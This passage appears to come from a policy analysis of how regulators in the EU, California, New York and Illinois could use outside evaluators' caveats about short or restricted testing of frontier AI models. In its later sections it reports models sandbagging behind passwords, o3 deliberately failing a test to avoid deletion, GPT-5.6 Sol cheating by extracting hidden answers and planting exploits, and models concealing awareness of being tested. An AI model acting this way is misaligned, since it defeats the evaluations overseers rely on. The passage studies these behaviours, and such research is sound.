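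The elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could do. If the developer's own risk scenario involves a well-funded group that could train the model further, tests that relied on prompts alone don't meet this standard. The elicitation must also match the way people will use the model, with equivalent scaffolding and tools. Outsiders can check this second standard more easily, because they can compare the tests with the developer's own products. If an evaluator reports that it used only simple agent scaffolds, as METR did for o3, and the developer sells the same model inside an elaborate coding agent, anyone who buys the product can see the difference.

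The term "state of the art" also gives a reason to compare companies. The European Commission defines it in the glossary as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published methods with Appendix 3.2. The methods it recorded included flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A developer that used one attempt and a tight token limit on a similar test would have to explain why.

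But a caveat about an outside test is only a small part of an elicitation case. Let *M*ₒ be the ability that the outside evaluator measured and *M*d the ability that the developer measured. If both results are valid lower bounds, the best estimate the developer had was the larger of the two. The enforcer has to show that

*R* − max(*M*ₒ, *M*d) is material.

METR's statement that it expected higher performance from o3 supports the claim that the model could do better than METR measured, but it does not establish anything about what OpenAI measured. If OpenAI's own staff had already reached that higher performance, METR's low score did not harm OpenAI's risk assessment.

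An enforcer might try to avoid this problem by challenging only the developer's methods. Appendix 3.2 requires good techniques, and the text leaves room to argue that a developer breaks that commitment by using outdated ones, even if the model turns out to have no hidden dangerous capability. This would be a much smaller case, though, because the Commission must consider the gravity of the infringement when it sets a fine, and using poor methods is less serious if they didn't miss a dangerous capability.

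#### The safety margin

A typical caveat better fits Measure 4.1 of the Code, which requires signatories to add a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must take into account possible "under-elicitation of model evaluations". Signatories must then describe it in the Model Report, the safety document they send to the AI Office by the time they release a model.

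Suppose the evaluator wrote before the release that it could not set an upper bound on the model's ability, and the model scored just below the threshold *T*. A developer that allowed a margin *m* would treat the model as below the threshold only if the score plus *m* was less than *T*. If the Model Report contains no margin for elicitation, or one too small to cover the gap the evaluator described, the enforcer can argue that the developer ignored a known uncertainty. The caveat shows that the uncertainty existed and that the developer knew about it, so the enforcer can make this argument without proving how capable the model really was.

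A caveat published after a model's release, as in METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could also oblige a developer to re-examine its risk assessment under the Code. Signatories undertake to update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for releasing the model no longer holds. One of the Code's examples is a development suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

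#### Testing the model again

The Commission can also try to measure *R* itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance if the information it has requested is not enough. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through an API or by other means, including source code.

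The European Commission's procedural rules from July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allow much more access than evaluators usually receive. Access may include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so that it does not see what the evaluators tried.

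A caveat about missing access would be a good reason to use these powers, and a second test could supply the measurement missing from the caveat. If testers with full access get the model to do something that a four-day test missed, the enforcer has evidence of hidden capability. The developer could still reasonably object if the new test used techniques that nobody had at the time of the release, because Article 55 requires testing that reflects the state of the art, which would not have included them. The second test would therefore need to include a run with the tools available on the release date.

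The Commission may have trouble finding testers. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and many experienced evaluators have such contracts.

Unlike Appendix 3.2, California's SB 53 does not require a developer to elicit a model's abilities to any particular standard, so poor elicitation violates it only if the developer promised better elicitation or described its testing misleadingly.

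### Misleading descriptions of the testing

#### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates.

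A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The statute does not define "extent", so a developer could name its evaluators and say in a sentence what each one tested. Someone could argue that this is not enough, because a reader cannot judge the extent of an evaluator's involvement without knowing, for example, that it lasted four days. But the statute does not expressly require developers to publish dates, access levels or the evaluator's own caveats.

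The ban on misleading statements is more promising for an enforcer. It has two parts:

- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.
- A large frontier developer also may not make one about how it implements, or complies with, its own safety framework.

Neither part applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest belief therefore does not protect the developer if no reasonable company would have held it.

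Caveats are good evidence of whether a developer's claims were reasonable, because evaluators normally send developers a draft before publication. Suppose an evaluator's draft says that it could not set an upper bound on a model's cyber abilities, and the developer then writes that outside testing "confirmed" that the model is below its cyber threshold. The developer would struggle to explain why its claim was reasonable, because it had already received the evaluator's caveat. The enforcer would not have to show that the model was above the threshold.

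Real examples are less clear. OpenAI left METR's caveat out of its o3 summary in April 2025, before SB 53 existed. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card left out METR's word "preliminary", but a charge over that looks weak, because the statute bans misleading statements, and an omission counts only if it makes what the developer did write misleading.

The statement must also concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A misleading statement about how well a model writes software would fall outside the ban unless the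 enforcer could connect it to one of these dangers.

Public promises about access may eventually create more of these cases. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's. If a company later describes such an arrangement as complete and its evaluator reports that it couldn't see the relevant systems, the evaluator's caveat directly contradicts the company's statement. It is harder to call a promise false when the company has not kept it yet.

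#### The EU

In the EU, the clearest disclosure duties concern what developers tell the Commission. A signatory's Model Report must describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, and what access and other resources it gave its own testing teams and outside evaluators. It must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office can therefore compare the developer's account of the testing window with the evaluator's. The office would have an obvious reason to ask about a mismatch like the one between OpenAI's and METR's figures for o3.

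Article 101 also allows fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The phrase appears in a clause about the Commission's formal requests, so it most clearly covers answers to those requests and may not cover a public system card. For those answers, the standard is stricter than California's in one respect, because it expressly covers incomplete information. A developer that told the Commission an evaluator had 20 days, when it had eight, could be fined for the answer even if eight days were enough for the test.

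### Breaking the developer's own framework

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The statute does not tell developers how to test their models. It makes a company's published promises legally binding, and how strict those duties are depends largely on the company's wording.

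The companies have worded their commitments on outside testing loosely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three frameworks. In these, Anthropic says evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind says it incorporates external evaluations "as appropriate". A caveat that an evaluator had four days does not show that a company broke any of these promises, because the company can say that more time was not feasible or appropriate.

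A caveat is more useful where a framework makes a definite commitment about the developer's own tests, such as running a particular evaluation before release or applying stronger safeguards unless the developer can rule out a capability. In the second case, an evaluator's statement that nobody could set an upper bound on the capability would be evidence that the developer had not ruled it out. The enforcer has to use the version of the framework in force on the release date. Large developers may change their frameworks, but SB 53 requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

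The watchdog group's accusation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex was a charge of this kind. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the law may be enforced only in egregious cases. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has no such requirement, so evaluators' voluntary reports are among the few outside checks on what developers say about themselves.

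SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the California Attorney General can sue for them. A company can be penalized for making misleading statements, not following its framework, or not publishing a compliant transparency report. That fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so the publicity and the chance to obtain internal documents may matter more. The Attorney General can also sue under the state's general unfair competition law, as Bonta did in November, and seek a court order requiring the company to change its conduct.

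In the EU, signatories similarly commit to implementing their frameworks. They must review at least once a year whether they have followed them, and record any failure to do so and the reasons. This review would be among the first documents for the AI Office to request in a framework case, since the developer may have recorded in it that it gave an evaluator less time than planned.

### New York, Illinois and the bills that may follow

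New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's model. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A caveat would probably serve the same purposes as in California, mainly to help show whether a developer followed its framework and described its testing accurately.

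Illinois goes further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The law, as quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The audits start in 2028, and Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer.

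The audit checks whether the developer followed the law, not how capable the model is. An auditor could find that a developer followed its framework perfectly even though the framework allowed a four-day evaluation. But the auditor will presumably read the evaluators' reports, and a caveat that contradicts the developer's account would be hard to leave out of the audit. Unlike California, Illinois will therefore have a regular process from 2028 in which somebody has to consider these caveats.

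None of these laws appears to set a binding minimum testing window:

| Law or code | Position | Outside evaluators | Minimum testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Not mentioned | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | None fixed; at least 20 business days "appropriate for most" risks and methods |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer must publish the extent of their involvement | None |
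| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Follows California's model | None apparent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | None apparent |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designation for qualified evaluators; no duty to use them | None apparent |

SB 813 lets organisations that evaluate AI apply to a California agency for official designation. Kalkar and colleagues explain that applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to hire designated evaluators. Designation might eventually make an evaluator's caveat more persuasive, but a developer that gives a designated evaluator three days to test a model does not violate SB 813.

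Two federal proposals would make outside assessment compulsory. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers to be audited twice a year by organisations licensed mainly by CAISI. The draft would also override some state AI laws and, depending on which ones, could remove the disclosure and framework charges that California now allows.

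### Enforcement so far

No enforcer appears to have brought any of the four charges over a caveat, and the AI Office's August requests for information appear to be its furthest formal step so far. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues, or discussions with a developer about its practices, as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office may use its formal powers if those dialogues are not enough. A developer could quietly settle a complaint about a short testing window in such a dialogue by promising more time for the next model, so the public might never learn that a caveat had had an effect.

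The Commission's investigation of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, is not a precedent, because it falls under a law that regulates online services and does not concern how anyone tested a model's dangerous capabilities. The Commission opened it under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

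If the AI Office did pursue an access or elicitation charge, the possible fine would be far larger than in California. For a company with €20 billion in worldwide annual turnover, the 3% ceiling would be €600 million. The alternative ceiling of €15 million applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. It must also take commitments under the Code into account, though Article 101 does not specify whether signing should reduce a fine or breaking a commitment should increase it.

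The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings first and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file. If the findings cite a caveat, people who have read the developer's own test results would therefore answer it in detail. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can act sooner by ordering interim measures based on an apparent infringement, including keeping a model off the market.

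Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. A caveat from 2026 could therefore still matter in 2031, when researchers may know much better what the model could do.

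## Estimating how much capability a short or restricted test misses

A claim that a model's capabilities were under-elicited depends on how much capability the testing missed, but evaluators rarely estimate that amount in their caveats. Researchers have measured it in experiments and found gains ranging from almost nothing to about sevenfold, depending on what the original test lacked and which skill it covered. Any estimate therefore has to start with what the evaluator could not do.

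### What a deadline cuts short

Charnock and colleagues treat testing windows of one to three weeks as short. They write that this is usually too little time for evaluators to design new methods, adapt existing ones, build a scaffold for the particular model or rerun failed tests. They assume the number of staff stays the same, so a larger team might manage more.

When a deadline ends debugging early, some of the recorded failures have nothing to do with the model's ability. Anyone who has the records of the runs can estimate how much these lower the score. Suppose the model solved a share *q* of the tasks, faults in the set-up caused a share *s* of its failures, and the model would have solved a share *r* of those tasks once somebody had repaired the faults. The corrected score is

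*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s* × *r*.

If the model solved 40% of the tasks, faults caused a quarter of its failures, and it could have solved half of those tasks without the faults, correcting for them raises its score to 47.5%. An evaluator that had no time to rerun a test may still have the transcripts, and reading them takes far less work than testing the model again.

It is unclear whether more work on the scaffold would have helped. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and neither agent appeared to give Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon. An enforcer therefore cannot assume that a developer's own product brings out more capability than an outsider's set-up. But METR tested only two models and used its standard scaffolds, so the result is poor evidence about a scaffold built in two days for an unfamiliar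 model.

Better prompts and scaffolds also help little when the tasks are too easy to reach the model's limit, as happened with Mythos 5. Writing harder tasks is slow, partly because someone has to find out how long a skilled person takes, which can require 20 hours of that person's work for a single task. Until those tasks exist, the evaluator has no data on how much capability the test missed.

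Running each task fewer times makes the average success rate less certain, but does not by itself bias it downward. It does reduce the number of tasks that the model solves at least once, which matters more than the average for a cyberattack that only has to work once.

### What each kind of access permits

Restricted access limits which techniques an evaluator can try, no matter how much time it has. The table follows Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy, and the last column gives the kind of under-elicitation that each level of access helps reduce.

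| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this helps to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and build scaffolds. If the developer agrees, also read the raw reasoning, use a helpful-only version, switch off safety filters and compare checkpoints | Weak prompts; refusals and blocked answers that look like inability |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data, change how it selects each word, read word probabilities and view some internal activity | Abilities that prompts fail to bring out; imprecise estimates from few runs |
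| White-box | Read and change all the model's internal activity, and fine-tune it towards any objective the evaluator chooses | Abilities that safety training suppresses or the model conceals |

In this scheme, the raw reasoning and the helpful-only version both count as black-box access, so an evaluator who writes "we had black-box access" may have had both or neither. The difference is large because it is hard to tell a deliberate failure from real inability without the reasoning, and refusals hide part of what the model can do when the evaluator has no helpful-only version.

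Deeper access can make up for some lost time. An evaluator that can see the probability of each possible next word can estimate a success rate more precisely from fewer runs. But according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators generally need more time to use additional kinds of access. Extra documents, for example, are of little value to a team with no time to read them. An evaluator that had three days with an API might not have measured much more with three days of white-box access.

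As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, so there was no direct evidence of how much more capability it would reveal. The available experiments cover larger token budgets and fine-tuning.

### Experiments that measured the gain

#### Larger token budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five public benchmarks. They raised the token budget well above the usual level, had each model summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up, and let it submit answers repeatedly. They ran every task five times telling the model whether each answer was right, and five times telling it only that the software had saved its answer.

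The table shows the average gain from the larger budget in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which uses points on its own scale. Where published budgets vary, the baseline is the highest one. The last column compares the model's first answers with the best result it reached over repeated answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain from larger budget | Effect of repeated answers |
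|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 1.11 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 1.71 times |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 1.19 times |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.27 times |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 1.40 times |

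The two largest gains varied between models by 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 tasks. The figures for repeated answers also need care, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers doubled the score when the model learned which ones were right, but multiplied it by only 1.39 when it did not. The higher figure is more relevant to a hacker, who can usually see whether an exploit worked, than to someone who can't check a model's advice on biology.

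An evaluator's complaint about a small token budget is therefore weak evidence of missed capability unless we know the budget's size. In a software test that already allowed 16 million tokens per attempt, nearly doubling the budget barely improved performance. But the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

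The largest gains came in hacking. The UK institute estimated the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter measure than METR's 50% horizon. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In the institute's data, an AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work, so a fixed cap first cuts off the long tasks that would show a long horizon.

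A developer could not easily argue that a larger token budget costs too much. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, the average attempt at 50 million tokens cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The total bill grows with the number of tasks and repeats, but remains small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. The extra computation also takes little skill to use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's study of simulated networks, describes the gains from larger budgets as "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator".

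A determined attacker could also get more out of a model than these budget increases did. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and only general methods, and they call their results a conservative lower bound. On the institute's set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at the largest budget.

#### Fine-tuning

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the conditions of a real outside test. Researchers from the UK institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One prepared five models and trained two of them to perform worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Each of those two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with the password, which showed that it had the ability. The other team, of three or four people, had to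 identify the underperforming models without knowing how any of the five had been trained.

The testers first had 160 person-hours, about a week of full-time work for four people. They could prompt the models, read transcripts and examine internal activity, but they could not train the models. They classified one model out of five correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. They then had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models, and they classified two correctly, which is still worse than random guessing.

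The testers were much better at recovering the hidden ability than at working out which models had hidden it. Training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model, while prompting was unreliable. The honest models sometimes improved too. Those improvements are false alarms in a search for deception, but they may be part of the capability that a test missed. They are not conclusive evidence of it, because training can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already knew.

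Training recovered the hidden ability only when the examples came from a test on which the models had been underperforming. Training them to stop refusing did not recover it. In an earlier study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), training on examples from a restricted subject area worked better. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model but has no good worked examples of, say, a dangerous laboratory procedure could therefore still miss the ability.

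An evaluator's statement that it could not fine-tune the model is strong evidence of a possible blind spot, but it doesn't show how much capability the test missed. Taylor and colleagues made their models underperform on purpose, and they warn that full capability may be easier to elicit from these models than from one that underperforms without being made to. Even fine-tuning does not guarantee that a test reaches a model's full capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate the worst a model could do by fine-tuning it, and says the attempt might still have fallen short, partly because the training data were limited in size and variety.

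### Comparing the gap with the threshold

A caveat matters more when the score is just under the capability threshold, and a simple rule shows how near it has to be. Suppose *M* is the measured result, *T* is the threshold and *g* is the largest gain that better testing could plausibly have produced, so that *g* = 1.5 means a result half as high again. The caveat matters to the threshold decision when

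*M* < *T* and *g* × *M* ≥ *T*.

For example, suppose an evaluator measured a time horizon of *M* = 12 hours and the developer's threshold was *T* = 16 hours, a figure invented for this example. The model would reach the threshold only if the test had missed a gain of at least a factor of 16/12, or about 1.33.

That is a small shortfall by the standards of recent progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, an increase from 12 to 16 hours takes

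3.6 × log₂(16/12) ≈ 1.5 months.

If the evaluator had measured 2 hours instead, the model would need an eightfold gain, or almost 11 months of progress, to reach the threshold. Even the sevenfold gain from the UK institute's hacking tests would bring it only to 14 hours. The same statement about limited time could therefore change the conclusion about one model but not another.

#### Choosing a plausible gain

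The value of *g* should come from an experiment that resembles the test. If the 12-hour result came from hacking tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the evidence for a gain of 1.33 is strong. The institute's sevenfold increase in horizon took 20 times as many tokens. If each doubling of tokens between those two budgets multiplied the horizon by the same factor, about 1.6 times the tokens would have been enough to raise it from 12 hours to 16. If the 12-hour result came from software tasks with a generous budget and a well-tested scaffold, the experiments give much less reason to expect a gain that large.

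Multiplying gains together, such as one for tokens and another for the scaffold, would usually count part of the same gain twice. A model can use 50 million tokens only if its scaffold condenses earlier work, and the UK institute wrote that it could not precisely separate the contributions of the scaffold and the model. Gains in percentage points also cannot go into the formula as multipliers of a time horizon, because an extra 12 points on a mathematics benchmark has no fixed equivalent in hours.

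How sure an enforcer must be about *g* depends on the charge. To argue that a developer's safety margin was too small, the enforcer may only need to show that a gain of 1.33 was plausible, because the margin exists to cover uncertainty. In the example, the developer would have needed a margin of more than four hours to cover that gain. To prove that the developer under-elicited the model, the enforcer needs evidence that a material gain would probably have appeared, which usually means rerunning the test.

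#### Uncertainty in the measured result

The example treats 12 hours as exact, but real estimates are much less precise. In explaining the limits of its method, METR (2026) cited Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, which had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the same proportions, a 12-hour estimate would have an interval from about 4.5 to 51 hours. The model might already be past the 16-hour threshold even if the test missed none of its capability, or it might need about a 3.5-fold gain to reach it. An expert witness should apply the rule to the middle and both ends of the interval.

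The human times behind the estimate are also uncertain. The UK institute estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for one simulated corporate network in its study of multi-step attacks, but roughly 20 hours in *More compute, more capability*. The second estimate is about 1.4 times the first, a larger ratio than the 1.33 in the example. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A 12-hour result would become 15.4 to 17.6 hours, a range that includes the threshold. But this correction raises the figures for every model, so if the developer had set its threshold by comparison with earlier models, the threshold should rise too. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, so the estimate of 1.5 months is more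 reliable than the 12-hour result.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks of 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, equal multipliers add nearly equal difficulty, so the rule is safer for results measured in hours than in minutes.

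### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of better access

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful test of whether deeper access is enough to reveal the capability that restricted tests miss, because METR had more access than most evaluators get. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint and the raw reasoning and, under a confidentiality agreement, a "railfree" version, a guide to setting up Codex and answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's risk claims.

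METR still could not settle on a time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
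|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a bigger spread than any gain in the elicitation experiments above. Sol falls below the invented 16-hour threshold under METR's usual method and far above it under the others. Neither extreme is obviously right. A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some skill at finding weaknesses, but it hasn't shown that it can do the task. Yet a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure could make the result too low.

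More access to the same model would not decide which method to use, but more time might have helped by letting METR repair the tasks that Sol had exploited and rerun them. Excluding the cheating attempts had removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, and it could test this with further runs.

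METR based its judgement mainly on other evidence. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

Evaluators can have similar doubts even when they have access to a company's internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about it.

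### Models that recognise a test

Longer testing works poorly if the model can tell it is being tested and changes its behaviour. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave to o3 in 2025, with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

If a model fails every attempt because it recognises the test, repeating the test for another month would mostly produce more failures. The calculation that 59 straight failures rule out a success rate of 5% or more assumes that the attempts are independent. These failures share one cause, so further runs would make the evaluator more confident in an estimate that is too low.

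Reading the model's reasoning reveals some of its awareness of being tested, but probably not most of it. O'Brien reports that in the UK institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of awareness in the model's internal activity 6.5% of the time, but in its written reasoning only 0.8% of the time.

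Recognising a test does not prove that a model held anything back. The best evidence that it affects behaviour is an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. These figures measure o3's behaviour rather than its capability, so they cannot supply a value of *g* for a capability threshold. Apollo Research uses them to argue for giving evaluators deeper access, which would benefit Apollo itself, but the researchers could not have measured the effect without being able to change the model's reasoning.

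When there are signs that a model recognised its tests, a caveat about restricted access may therefore be more important than one about a short window. Training on one example recovered the performance hidden from Taylor and colleagues' testers, which ten more days of ordinary prompting would not have done. METR noticed substantial awareness of the test environment in Sol. It warned that whether future models have merely learned to evade monitoring is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because validation takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

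## Moving from the evaluator's limits to the developer's own testing

Even a good estimate of what an outside test missed leaves the developer with an answer, because its own staff may have found the missing capability. An elicitation charge therefore requires both the evaluator's result *M*ₒ and the developer's result *M*d to be materially below *R*, the ability that reasonable further effort would have brought out. A caveat about the outside test is direct evidence only about *M*ₒ. Four other facts could connect it to the developer:

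- The developer relied on the outside result to rule out a capability.
- The developer's own tests had the same limits.
- The evaluator warned the developer before the release.
- The same evaluator later measured more.

Limits that the developer shared with the evaluator matter most to a charge of under-elicitation, because they give a reason to think the developer's own measurement, *M*d, was low too. A later, higher measurement helps to establish *R*. Evidence about what the developer relied on and what warnings it received shows how it used the information it had, so this evidence is more useful for proving negligence or an inadequate safety margin.

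### Reliance on the outside result

A developer relies on an outside test if the developer's conclusion would be weaker without it. System cards seldom make clear whether this is the case. In the card that covers Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model remains well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research, and adds that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". Anthropic can say that it used METR's work only as corroboration, but METR reached its view partly from information Anthropic gave it, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

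OpenAI has been more explicit about some of its outside work. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology experts tried their own scenarios on helpful-only models for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI included the exercise in its overall assessment for deployment, so an expert's complaint about too little time would have concerned evidence that OpenAI used.

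Outsiders sometimes review the developer's methods instead of running their own tests. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate their worst-case abilities, then spent several weeks taking recommendations from outside reviewers. It changed the fine-tuning process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions. A rejected suggestion about elicitation would be a warning about *M*d itself, published with the developer's response.

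METR had similar access when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk. It read an unredacted draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, received written answers and interviewed key employees. If a reviewer with that access criticises the developer's tests, an enforcer does not have to infer anything from the limits of an outside test.

### Signs that the developer's tests had the same limits

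A developer has the model's weights and can train the model freely, so it rarely faces an evaluator's limits on access. But it may well face the same release deadline, or use the same weak scaffold or faulty checkpoint. According to OpenAI's playbook, the company now gives evaluators guidance on eliciting as much as possible from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. The more closely evaluators follow that guidance, the more likely a weakness in their set-up also affected OpenAI's own testing.

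Sometimes the developer publishes a caveat about its own tests. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that its results on a set of hacking exercises "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better scaffolding or elicitation could substantially improve them. OpenAI concluded in the same card that the GPT-5 models did not meet its threshold for high cyber risk. The caveat applies directly to *M*d, but OpenAI introduced it with "As always", which suggests that it would have written the same about any model.

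The card's results from simulated networks are more informative. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of them twice in 30 attempts. OpenAI thought this was probably because the two models built their solutions differently, with gpt-5-thinking typically producing shorter runs. A larger model that scores lower because it stops sooner may do better in a set-up that keeps it working, so an enforcer should ask whether OpenAI tried one.

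The number of attempts mattered too. ChatGPT agent solved the same scenario once in 30 attempts, although it had failed all 16 attempts reported in its system card. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, the chance of 16 straight failures was (29/30)^16, or about 58%. The earlier score of zero was therefore poor evidence that the model could not solve the scenario.

#### When somebody else gets a higher score

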